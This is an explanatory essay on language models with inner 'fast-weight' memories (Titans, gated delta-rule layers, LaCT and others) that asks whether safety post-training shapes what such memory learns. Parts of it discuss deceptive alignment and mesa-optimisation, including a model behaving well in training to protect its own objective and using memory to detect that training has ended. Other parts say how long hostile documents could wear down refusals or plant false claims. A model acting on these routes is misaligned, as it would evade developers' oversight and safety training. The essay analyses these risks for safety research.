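# Whether safety training constrains what a model's inner memory learns during use

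## Models that train part of themselves while they read

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most language models, the weights stop changing when training ends. Such a model can read a whole novel and answer questions about it without any change to its weights.

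Some newer models, unlike most, contain a component whose weights keep changing during use, with each stretch of text the model reads. The idea goes back at least to the "fast weight" networks that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1992. Interest in it has revived because long inputs require so much computation in the standard architecture, the transformer. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A component of fixed size that compresses the earlier text into its own weights needs the same amount of computation for every token.

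This matters for safety because developers do their safety training before release. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, they train it further, in a stage called post-training, to refuse harmful requests and follow their policy. If part of the model then keeps training on whatever a user supplies, the earlier safety training might shape what that part learns, or it might only have set the starting point for that learning.

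### Two loops

Such a model has two training loops, one inside the other. The outer loop is ordinary training, which the developer runs and then stops. The inner loop runs whenever the model reads, both during training and in use. According to *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research paper on this kind of memory, the inner loop optimises the memory's parameters while holding all others fixed, and the outer loop optimises those others.

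The parameters that stay fixed in use are the slow weights. The component that the inner loop changes is the inner memory, or the fast weights, written W_t after t updates. Its state before any input is the starting state, W_0. The procedure that turns W_(t−1) and a new piece of input x_t into W_t is the update rule, and some of the slow weights, the update-rule parameters φ, help to define it:

W_t = U_φ(W_(t−1), x_t)

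*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) uses nearly the same formula as a common description of several architectures. During use, W_t changes while φ stays fixed.

What the memory stores are associations between vectors, which are lists of numbers. For each token the model computes a key, a value and a query. The key acts as a label to file something under, the value is the content to file, and the query is a label to look up. Transformers use the same vectors, but a transformer keeps every key and value it has computed and compares each new query with all the keys, so its store grows with the text. An inner memory keeps no such list. It is a function, in some designs a small neural network, that takes in a key and returns a value, and the update rule adjusts its weights so that the right value comes out. After a contract has named a tenant, say, the weights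 should have shifted so that a query resembling "tenant" returns something resembling the name. (Real keys and values are rarely so legible.)

Researchers call this approach test-time training, in which "test time" means during use. According to an NVIDIA introduction to the subject, some models update their fast weights to reduce the error in binding a key to its value, while others update them to improve at the final task, such as predicting the next word. Titans, an architecture from Google Research, uses the first method.

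### One update in Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses a small multilayer network as the memory. The symbols W, η and μ below correspond to M, θ and η, respectively, in that paper.

An update begins with two multiplications. The model takes x_t, its internal representation of the current token, and multiplies it by two learned matrices, the key projection P_K and the value projection P_V:

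k_t = x_t P_K,  v_t = x_t P_V

It then feeds the key to the memory as it stands and compares what comes out with the value. The inner loss is the squared distance between them:

ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t) = ‖W_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖²

W(k) is the output of the memory network with weights W and input k. If the loss is zero, the memory already returns this value for this key, so no correction is needed for this token.

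Next the model computes the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, which gives, for each weight in the memory, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A step against the gradient reduces the loss. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", by analogy with how people remember events that violate their expectations. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a later post for general readers, gives the example of a memory that holds a summary of a financial report when a picture of a banana peel arrives. The gradient is large, so the memory changes a lot. If the memory's state already points to an animal, the word "cat" changes it very little. Surprise in this sense is an amount of recall error, and whether reducing it amounts to a goal is a separate question.

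The gradient alone has a drawback. After a few surprising tokens it can shrink to almost nothing, and the memory then misses what comes next, which may be the part worth keeping. Titans therefore adds momentum, a running total of recent gradient steps:

S_t = μ_t S_(t−1) − η_t ∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

The number η_t sets how strongly the current token changes the memory, and μ_t sets how much the updates from recent tokens carry over into the current one. The value of μ_t can fall towards zero when the subject changes and rise towards one when a token is related to those just before it.

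Then the memory forgets a little and takes the step:

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_(t−1) + S_t

The forgetting gate α_t ranges from 0, which keeps everything already in the memory, to 1, which erases it. The model computes η_t, μ_t and α_t afresh from each token it reads, and in this sense all three are gates.

Suppose the memory is a single number, 2, the key is 1 and the value is 5, so the memory returns 2 where it should return 5. The loss is 9 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. With η = 0.1, μ = 0.5, α = 0.05 and no earlier momentum, S is 0.6 and the new memory is 0.95 × 2 + 0.6 = 2.5. If the model reads the same pair again, the gradient is −5, S is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the memory becomes 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.175. After two readings, the loss has dropped from 9 to about 3.3.

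To read from the memory, the model multiplies its current representation, x_t, by a third matrix, P_Q, to get a query, q_t = x_t P_Q. It then passes the query through the memory to get the output y_t = W_t(q_t), without changing any weights. The order of reading and writing varies. The Titans variant that treats memory as extra context cuts the text into segments. For each segment, it queries the old memory, applies attention to the segment together with the retrieved output, and only then updates the memory on the output of the attention. The memory's input in that variant has therefore already passed through many slow weights.

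### What people choose and what training sets

The table sorts the parts of a Titans update by where they come from.

| Part | What sets it | Does it change in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss, gradient descent with momentum and forgetting, depth of the memory | The designers, by hand | No |
| Key and value projections P_K, P_V (part of φ) | The outer loop | No |
| Functions that compute the gates (part of φ) | The outer loop | No |
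| Gate values η_t, μ_t, α_t | Those functions, from each token | Yes |
| Query projection P_Q | The outer loop | No |
| Starting state W_0 | The outer loop | No |
| Memory W_t | The inner loop | Yes |

Architectures differ in how much of this list training can affect. The designers fix the form of the loss, "recall the value from the key", but the projections P_K and P_V, which are easy to overlook, determine what counts as a key and a value. Two models with the same loss formula and different projections would store different things from the same page of text. Similarly, the gates' values depend on the input, but the functions that compute them do not.

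One experiment weakly suggests that an inner update is only as useful as the slow weights around it allow. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans themselves because Google had published no code. They froze the transformer part of their model and updated only the memory, through the recall loss, on a collection of news articles. After 50 passes the accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen projections may have stopped suiting the memory as it changed. This is weak evidence about the original Titans, because the rebuilt model was small and split its input into short chunks, and because making 50 passes over a dataset is very different from reading a document once.

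### How developers post-train a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a smaller set of chosen examples. People or other models write each prompt and the response the developer wants, such as a request for help with a poison and a refusal with an explanation. Training raises the probability of each token in the response, given everything before it. The loss is the prediction error, which the developer usually counts only on the response.

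In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, human raters say which they prefer, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. The language model then writes new responses, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for diverging from the starting model, because training hard for a high score tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

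Direct preference optimisation uses the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model. Given a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( b · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b is a constant the developer picks. The loss falls as the model, compared with its earlier copy, comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

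In their standard form, these methods score the text a model produces, and none has a term for the contents of an inner memory. Corrections to the text may still propagate back to the update rule, because the text depends on what the memory returned, which depends on how the rule wrote to it.

### Three questions in one

Whether safety training constrains what an inner memory learns is really three questions, and they could well have different answers.

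*Can post-training change the update rule?* It can if the correction reaches φ. Kim and Kothari provide an example where it does, though they aimed to improve recall, not safety. They took two public models, LaCT, whose memory is a small nonlinear network, and DeltaNet, whose memory is a matrix, and post-trained them on event logs from simulated text-adventure worlds. Among the events they inserted questions about facts that had appeared at least 4,096 tokens earlier. The training left the update formula unchanged but adjusted the slow weights that affect how the memory is written, kept and read. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts, LaCT scored 31.08%, against 25.60% for a control that saw only the event logs. DeltaNet rose from 21.16% to 22.48%, but the statistical interval for that gain includes zero.

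*Does safety post-training change it in practice?* A training correction can reach a parameter but hardly change it. Kim and Kothari trained all of their models' weights at once, so some of the improvement in answers could come from better reading from memory, and the scores alone do not show how much the writing to memory changed. They also designed their questions to force a long gap between fact and answer. Ordinary safety examples are often a short prompt and a short refusal, which leaves few memory updates for the correction to pass through. Safety training therefore seems likely to change φ less than their training did, but this is an inference that would need to be tested on a safety-trained model.

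An update rule might change a good deal and still let the memory store anything a user supplies. For example, it might become better at keeping facts over long stretches of text, including harmful facts. A constraint would mean that, even on inputs the developer never anticipated, the memory does not learn certain associations, or learns them without changing what the model does.

### When the memory is cleared, and when it carries over

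How much harm a bad update could do depends on how long the memory lasts. Usually the memory starts from W_0 for every new context, such as a document or a conversation, and the system clears it at the end. In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because typically nothing the memory has acquired carries over to a new context. A bad update then affects one conversation, and the next user gets the state that the developer tested. One conversation may still be very long, as Behrouz and colleagues ran Titans on contexts of more than two million tokens.

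A service could also save W_t at the end of a session and load it at the start of the next. The memory is an array of numbers, and the update formula applies to a saved state exactly as it does to a fresh one. Kim and Kothari already do something similar during training. They branch off from the main sequence to ask a question, discard the branch, and resume the main sequence where they left it. The developer's tests of W_0 would then describe a memory state that a regular user's model no longer has.

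*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Hope, a proof-of-concept variant of Titans whose memory modules update at different rates. The aim is continual learning, in which a model picks up new knowledge over time without losing the old. A module that updates slowly enough could keep its contents well past the end of one document if the model's operator chose not to reset it.

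The Titans paper uses "persistent memory" differently, to mean a set of learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. These vectors don't change during use, so they are slow weights.

### What people were using in late 2026

The publicly known Titans models are small. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with 170 million to 760 million parameters, the largest on 30 billion tokens. Google presented the design as research in December 2025, and a year later no developer appears to have confirmed using this type of memory in a product. Work on related methods continues. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one of them, In-Place TTT, which updates matrices already in the network's ordinary layers and so needs no separate memory module.

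A simpler relative has spread much further. In a gated delta-rule layer the memory is a single matrix, so that W(k) is just the product Wk, and there is no momentum. The layer first shrinks the old matrix, W′ = (1 − α_t) W_(t−1), and then corrects it:

W_t = W′ + η_t (v_t − W′k_t) k_tᵀ

The bracket holds the recall error. The formula is one step of gradient descent on ½‖W′k_t − v_t‖², which is to say one step of online linear regression, the fitting of a linear relation to data that arrive a point at a time. When the key has length one and η_t is 1, the new matrix returns v_t for k_t exactly, whatever it returned before. (Papers on these layers often write α for the share of the matrix that the layer keeps, where Titans has it as the share that the memory forgets.)

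Gated DeltaNet uses one forgetting gate for the whole matrix, while Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses a separate gate for each channel. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Complex KDA* that both have become backbones of large language models. Gated DeltaNet appears in model families including Alibaba's Qwen, and KDA appears in Moonshot's Kimi models and in models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI.

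These models are very large. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, of which 69 are KDA layers and 24 use a form of ordinary attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the weights on July 27, 2026, and on November 4 released those of a successor, K3.1 Pro, which keeps all 69 KDA layers. SemiAnalysis describes a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with 60 layers, in which there are three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) covered the August launch of a much larger model, which the cloud provider Vultr also lists as a mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention.

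Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the newest Qwen, on November 16, according to Yotta Labs' *Qwen 4* (2026), but its layer types remain unconfirmed. The most likely guess is that it uses Gated DeltaNet again. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba published in August, has Gated DeltaNet layers, and SemiAnalysis calls that model a preview of the Qwen4 architecture.

Models with an inner memory are in public use, and at least some of them have been through post-training of the kind described above, since Moonshot mentions a supervised fine-tuning stage in its notes on Kimi K3. These models seem to use the memory in its cleared form. An application using K3's interface is expected to send back the model's earlier messages, including its reasoning, at each turn of a conversation. This suggests that either the model rebuilds its memory from the text or the service restores it from a cache.

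The mixture of layers in these models complicates safety testing. About a quarter of the layers in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use ordinary attention, which can look back at earlier text directly. If one of these models starts to behave differently after a long and hostile document, the change may have come through the matrices, attention or both, and a tester cannot determine which from the model's answers alone.

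## What the inner memory is trained to do

In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues list the inner losses of about twenty architectures. Some use the squared error, as Titans does, some use a dot product that grows as the output aligns with the value, and a few sum the error over a window of recent tokens. All of them compare the memory's output with a value, and none has a term for whether the stored content is true or harmful, or for who supplied it.

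When the memory is a matrix W, the gradient of half the squared error for a key k and value v is (Wk − v)kᵀ, and its size is the length of the error times the length of the key. Suppose one document says a manager has authorised staff to share the lunch menu, and another says the manager has authorised them to share customers' passwords. If the two sentences produce keys of the same length, equally large errors and the same gate values, the memory changes by the same amount.

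Any difference in treatment must therefore come from the keys and values, the gates, or what the memory already holds. These could well differ for harmful requests, because the representation x_t has usually passed through earlier layers before it enters the projections, and those layers may already encode that a request looks suspicious. But outer training would have to produce that difference, since the loss formula does not. The same applies to the end-to-end variant of test-time training, in which the inner loop directly improves next-token prediction, because that objective applies to harmful text as well as harmless text.

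### How outer training chooses the task

With the formula fixed, outer training chooses what the memory recalls by learning the key and value projections. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, started with the task of reconstructing x_t from a corrupted copy of itself. They then let the outer loop learn the corruption, which became the key projection. Because not everything in x_t is worth remembering, they also let the outer loop learn the target, which became the value projection. They describe the outer loop as selecting one task from a family of reconstruction tasks.

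Suppose x_t has two components, one for the subject of a sentence and one for its tone. If the value projection copies the subject and drops the tone, errors about tone never enter the loss, so the memory does not store tone. A projection that did the reverse would give a memory for tone. Because the projection is linear, it drops the same directions for every token. To drop passwords only when the person asking has no right to them, it would need earlier layers to have already encoded that distinction in x_t.

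Trained models end up with different inner tasks even under the same formula. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built a language model whose memory layers find the best linear fit to all the keys and values so far, penalizing large weights and counting older pairs less. Titans instead takes a single gradient step per token. Each MesaNet layer holds several memories side by side, called heads. In almost every layer, the fitting problem became harder to solve in one or two heads as the text went on, but stayed easy in the others.

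Pretraining adjusts the projections to improve next-token prediction. A document that makes a false or dangerous claim early on will probably rely on it later, so a model that has stored the claim predicts the rest better. Pretraining should therefore train the projections to keep such claims, though this is an inference from the objective and no one has measured it.

### Whether this is mesa-optimisation

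*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. When an outer, or "base", optimiser finds a model that is itself an optimiser, AI safety researchers call that model a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

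Hubinger and colleagues worry that because programmers do not write the mesa-objective, it may match the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might head for red objects instead. They call closing this gap the inner alignment problem.

An inner memory literally fits the definition of an optimiser. It searches through possible settings of its weights by gradient descent, and its objective is the recall loss. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through parameters.

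It is less clear that the base optimiser "found" this optimiser, because the designers wrote the inner loop by hand. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) reserve the term "mesa-optimisation" for optimisation that a model acquires through training. They trained ordinary transformers to predict sequences from simulated dynamical systems, and found that the layers had learned to carry out a form of gradient descent on the context, which nobody had built in. The MesaNet paper takes a middle position, saying that outer training discovers the objectives of the inner loop, "though not the optimizers themselves". On this view, the optimiser is built in and the objective is partly learned. The learned part is what matters for inner alignment, which concerns a mismatch of objectives.

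A commenter on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about related work on transformers, argues that calling something an optimiser is uninformative unless it can adapt to a change of objective, since any program maximises some function. This objection has some force against a transformer that happens to reproduce one gradient step, but less against an inner memory, because the same procedure will minimise a different loss once someone changes the projections.

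### Why a recall loss is not a goal about the world

A system can meet the 2019 definition without having anything like a goal. The recall loss measures how closely two vectors inside the network match. An update lowers the error on what the model has just read, and calculating it doesn't involve predicting what the model will read next.

The inner loop has no means of favouring a model that steers its user towards dull, repetitive topics, even though this would lower the recall loss by leaving the memory less to correct. The model's own words do return to the memory as later input, but the inner gradient takes each input as fixed and does not trace it back to anything the model did.

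Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". For the classic worry to apply, the system would have to search over actions or plans, have an objective that concerns their outcomes, and have some model of how actions lead to outcomes. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training so that training doesn't change its real objective. This also requires the model to represent the training objective and to have an objective of its own that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.

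If these ingredients exist in a language model, they are more likely to be in the wider network, which produces the model's words and actions, than in the recall loss. An inner memory could still help such a network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a state carried from one training episode to the next would let a mesa-optimiser build on its earlier thinking, perhaps faster than training corrected its objective. They add that access to more memories than it had in training could help it detect that training was over. Both points apply only if the model already has a goal, and they matter most where a service saves W_t between sessions.

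A milder mismatch also exists even if the inner memory pursues no goal. The base objective is next-token prediction and the inner objective is recall, so better recall may not improve prediction.

### The case that it is linear attention

Liu, Elflein and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities found such a case in 2026. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, they go further, arguing from it that these memories do not work by storing and retrieving associations.

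Linear attention is attention without the softmax, the step that turns similarities between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. Without it, a model can add the products of values and keys into a single matrix as it reads, and multiply the query by that matrix:

y_t = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

Now take a memory network whose last layer is a matrix M with no bias term, and let h(x) be what the earlier layers pass to it, so that W(x) = M h(x). One gradient step adds g h(k)ᵀ to M, where g is the step size times the direction in which the output for k should move to reduce the loss. After t steps the output is

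y_t = (M_0 + Σ g_i h_(i−1)(k_i)ᵀ) h_t(q_t)

This has the same form as linear attention, with g_i in place of the values and the outputs of h in place of the keys and the query. Momentum changes only the weight on each g_i. The result holds for memories of any depth, as long as the last layer is linear and has no bias.

Liu and colleagues support this reading with experiments on three models: a language model with 760 million parameters and a smaller model that renders a scene from new camera angles, both using LaCT, and ViTTT, an image classifier. First they gave trained models extra gradient steps per update during use. The recall loss fell, but performance got worse. Next they trained models from scratch with the inner step reversed, so that each update increased the recall loss. They also used the key in place of the query when reading from the memory. Finally they removed components one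 at a time until only standard linear attention was left.

| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in dB (higher is better) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Inner step reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Standard linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

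Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. None of the changes affected any of the scores much. Liu and colleagues also plotted the view-rendering model's queries and keys and found that they occupied different regions, so the memory received queries unlike the keys it had trained on.

### How much the experiments show

The reversed step is the most striking of these results, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. LaCT and ViTTT use the dot-product loss, −⟨W(k), v⟩, for which reversing the step is the same as replacing v with −v. Outer training can compensate by flipping a sign in the slow weights, as Liu and colleagues explain. But a memory that stores the negative of each value is still storing values if the layers that read it are trained to read negatives.

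The squared error behaves differently. For a matrix memory, an ordinary step and a reversed one are

W_t = W_(t−1)(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

W_t = W_(t−1)(I + ηkkᵀ) − ηvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Flipping the sign of v repairs the last term only. The other term now amplifies whatever the memory held under that key, where the ordinary step would have cleared some of it. So I would not expect the result to carry over unchanged to Titans or Gated DeltaNet, which use the squared error, although nobody seems to have tried it.

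The other experiments are also compatible with genuine memory. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from extra steps to a mismatch between training and use, which would disrupt a genuine memory too. Reading with the key instead of the query still returns what the model stored under similar keys, so that result counts against the need for a separate query more than against retrieval.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of recall. In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) replaced an error-correcting update in the hidden layer of their memory with a linear-attention update. Perplexity on WikiText rose only from 25.46 to 25.62, but accuracy fell from 41.9% to 28.4% on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, and from 32.6% to 7.2% on finding a planted fact in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The published LaCT language model also has a branch of ordinary attention over nearby text,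 which could keep its perplexity low whatever the memory does.

Where researchers have measured recall directly, fitting the keys and values better tends to improve it. Von Oswald and colleagues report that, among models with a billion parameters, MesaNet averaged 41.8% on recall tests, against 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 39.6% for a gated form of linear attention. The last two figures give some support to Liu and colleagues, since Gated DeltaNet corrects errors one step at a time and did no better than gated linear attention.

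In *DeltaTTT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a LaCT-style memory. The model retrieved planted facts 28.3% of the time when updates accounted for what the memory already held, and 37.9% when they ignored it. But the score rose to 50.5% when each layer had its own recall target, which is easier to fit in one pass. This suggests that some nonlinear memories recall poorly because a single pass trains them poorly.

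The algebra is sound and does not rule out memory. Linear attention has its own inner loss, the dot product, and researchers have long treated it as a simple associative memory. Liu and colleagues showed that much of the machinery around LaCT's inner loop adds little to the scores they measured. They expect their results to extend to Titans and ATLAS but did not test either, and their analysis does not cover the end-to-end variant. None of their experiments concerned safety training.

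### What the memory takes from a document

On either reading, the memory still changes with its input. Each passage adds a term to the sum in the formula above, so a false claim in a user's document can affect every later output until the memory forgets it.

The formula and the slow weights determine what the inner loop minimises before the first token arrives, so a hostile document cannot give the loop a new aim. The document supplies only content, which makes "learning an objective" a misleading description of this change. That content may include instructions, which the rest of the network may then follow, but the same is true of text that a transformer reads through ordinary attention.

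In the experiments, performance held up in the models with the reversed step even though the recall loss rose with each update. A tester who watched only the recall loss could miss a harmful association that was affecting the model's answers, or flag one that was not. It would be safer to compare the model's answers after different inputs.

The linear-attention form shows developers where a constraint would have to apply. In the version of LaCT that scored best in Liu and colleagues' ablation, with a perplexity of 15.93, only the last layer of the memory changes during use, so the function h is fixed, like the other slow weights. If that model stored a dangerous claim differently from a harmless one, the difference would have to come from those fixed parts, and safety training would have to change them to create it.

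## Which parts of the update rule post-training can change

The most widely used kind of memory layer has a matrix as its memory. Most models with this kind of memory never learn a starting state for it, according to *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on Hope. The model in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts its memory at zero. Post-training has no W_0 to adjust in such a model, but it can adjust the projections and gates that determine what goes into the memory.

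Even when a model learns W_0, it can be a small part of what the model learns. In the layers that Sun and colleagues designed, W_0 has far fewer parameters than the projections. When they built a 125-million-parameter model one component at a time, making W_0 learnable worsened perplexity slightly, from 15.23 to 15.27, although the later components would not train stably without it. A learned step size improved perplexity from 12.35 to 11.99. These figures come from pretraining, but they suggest that the gates deserve at least as much attention as W_0.

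### How a correction reaches the update rule

Suppose a model reads a prompt of T tokens and then responds, and let L be the post-training loss on the response. Training adjusts φ using the gradient dL/dφ. For fixed token representations x_t, the part of this gradient that passes through the memory is

dL/dφ = Σ_(t=1…T) (∂L/∂W_T) · (∂W_T/∂W_t) · (∂W_t/∂φ)

The sum has one term for each write, and each term has three factors.

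∂L/∂W_T is how much the loss would change if the memory's contents at the end of the prompt changed slightly. It is zero if the response doesn't use the memory. In a model that also has ordinary attention layers, it may be small for short prompts because attention can access the request directly.

∂W_T/∂W_t is how much of a small change to the memory at write t is still there at the end of the prompt. It is itself a product, with one factor for every later write. In a gated delta-rule layer, write s multiplies the old memory by

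(1 − α_s)(I − η_s k_s k_sᵀ)

The forgetting gate shrinks everything a little, and the error correction shrinks whatever the memory holds under the current key.

∂W_t/∂φ is how much write t would change if φ changed slightly while W_(t−1) stayed fixed. A change to the value projection alters v_t, and its effect on the write grows with the step size η_t. The effect of changing the step size depends on the recall error. If the memory already returns the right value for this key, a larger or smaller step makes no difference.

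The starting state receives its correction by a single route, back through every write:

dL/dW_0 = (∂L/∂W_T) · (∂W_T/∂W_0)

A small example shows how the balance between the two shifts as a model reads. Let the memory be a single number, with a key of 1, a step size of 0.1 and no forgetting gate, and let the model read the same token n times. Each reading replaces a tenth of the memory with the value v, so that

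W_n = 0.9ⁿ W_0 + (1 − 0.9ⁿ) v

After one reading, nine times as much of a correction to the response goes to W_0 as to v. After seven readings, slightly more goes to v, which comes from the value projection and so from φ. The shift would be slower on real text, which has many different keys, because each write overwrites only what lies along its own key. Still, the more a model reads before it responds, the larger the share of the correction that goes to the update rule rather than to W_0.

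Pretraining uses this same path. Zhang and colleagues differentiate through the memory's updates so that the slow weights learn representations and gates that make those updates useful. Where the update contains a gradient, as in the layers of Sun and colleagues, training takes gradients of gradients, which standard software can do. Post-training changes only L. In reinforcement learning, the correction runs back through the memory from each response the model wrote. Direct preference optimisation has two such paths, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected one.

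The formula leaves out two things. First, the model's own response enters the memory token by token, so later parts of the response depend on writes from earlier parts as well as from the prompt. Second, post-training changes the earlier layers that produce x_t, so x_t is not really fixed. If those layers learn to mark a request as suspicious, the memory's contents can change even though φ does not.

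### Why the correction may be weak

The sum has one term per write, so a short prompt supplies few terms, and in some architectures none. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that divides text into chunks and updates its memory only after processing each chunk. The paper reports the best results with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens. If a harmful request and the refusal both fit into the first chunk, the model produces the whole refusal from W_0. The gradient for the parameters that shape the update is then exactly zero, and the simple view is right for such examples.

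The same holds for the end-to-end variant. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, update some of the model's ordinary layers once per batch of about 1,000 tokens. They contrast two ways to train the starting state, which are simplest to write for an update after every token:

L_naive = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_0)

L_E2E = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Here ℓ_t is the error in predicting token t. The naive loss scores predictions as if the model never updated, while the end-to-end loss scores each prediction with the weights the model would have by then. In a toy transformer without attention, updates helped only slightly after naive training, but after end-to-end training the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

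When a training example is shorter than one batch, the two losses are identical. A developer who fine-tuned such a model on short requests and refusals would therefore be doing naive training, whatever the software supported, and would be optimizing W_0 for its behavior before any update. Tandon and colleagues did not study instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so they did not measure how much this matters.

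Developers often pack several short examples into one long training sequence, but this adds useful writes only if the memory carries over from one example to the next. Feng and colleagues reset the memory at every document boundary. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning is more promising, since a response of many thousands of tokens causes many writes. But the memory would then mostly take in the model's own text rather than a hostile document.

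Forgetting weakens the signal from whatever writes there are. Behrouz and colleagues expand the Titans update into a sum over past tokens. Without momentum, and in the notation used above for Titans, it is

W_t = β_t W_0 − Σ_(i=1…t) η_i (β_t/β_i) ∇ℓ_i

where β_t is the product (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_t) and ∇ℓ_i is the inner gradient for token i. The ratio β_t/β_i is the share of write i that survives the forgetting gates, and it shrinks with every token that the model reads afterwards. If a long document tries to wear down a model's refusals and the harmful request comes at the end, training on the right refusal mostly corrects how the model writes the last part. It does less about the opening pages, and still less about W_0, whose share β_t is the smallest of all. In-Place TTT has no forgetting gate and simply adds its updates together, so there the early chunks do not fade in this way.

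Partial fine-tuning can shut φ out altogether. In low-rank adaptation, a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper, the developer picks certain matrices, leaves each original matrix P alone and trains a small addition to it:

P′ = P + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so their product has a low rank r. If the developer's list omits the key and value projections and the gates, φ keeps its pretrained value regardless of the gradient's size. If the list includes the value projection, training can change how the memory stores x_t, but only along r directions at most.

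Large developers do not seem to restrict themselves like this. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares transformers before and after post-training. Post-training changed all but two small arrays of the 339 arrays of weights in Qwen2.5-7B, and all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. The restriction probably matters more for people who fine-tune a released model on a small budget, including those who add their own safety training.

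Finally, the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model can hold φ back. With that penalty, reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises roughly

E[r] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and KL measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model, π_ref. For a small change Δ in the weights, the penalty is about (λ/2) ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F describes how strongly the responses react to a change in each direction. It therefore discourages changes to φ that noticeably alter the responses.

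But the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. A change in φ whose effects appear only after 50,000 tokens isn't penalised if no training prompt is that long. Such a change doesn't increase the reward either, so φ probably stays close to its pretrained value in these directions. The penalty is not evidence that the pretrained value is safe there.

A small gradient does not always produce a small change in a weight. Developers commonly train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a small gradient that keeps the same sign can move a weight about as far as a large one. The weight stays put only when its gradient is exactly zero throughout, as with short examples in In-Place TTT (apart from slight shrinkage if the developer uses weight decay). Short safety examples might therefore move the gates of a gated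 delta-rule layer further than you would expect from the size of the gradient, though not necessarily in a way that helps with long documents.

### What each architecture leaves open

How much of this applies to a model depends on which parts of the update rule its designers fixed. The table assumes that the developer fine-tunes all the weights.

| Architecture | What the designers fix | What outer training learns | What ordinary fine-tuning could alter |
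|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | Squared-error loss; gradient steps in batches of 16 tokens | Key, value and query projections; step-size gate; W_0 | What the memory stores, how strongly it writes, where it starts |
| Titans | Squared-error loss; form of momentum and forgetting | Projections and the short convolutions after them; gates; W_0 | All of the above, and how fast the memory forgets |
| Gated delta-rule layers | Squared-error step; usually a start at zero | Projections; write and forgetting gates | What the memory stores, how strongly it writes, how fast it forgets |
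| End-to-end test-time training | Next-token loss; fixed gradient step | W_0; the slow weights around the memory | Where the memory starts; its updates only through the surrounding layers |
| In-Place TTT | Dot-product loss; fixed step size | Convolution and projection that form the targets; layers that form the keys; W_0 | What the memory stores and where it starts |
| Hope | Squared-error loss; form of the update | Starting states of all its memories; query projection | The update rule that the model starts with |

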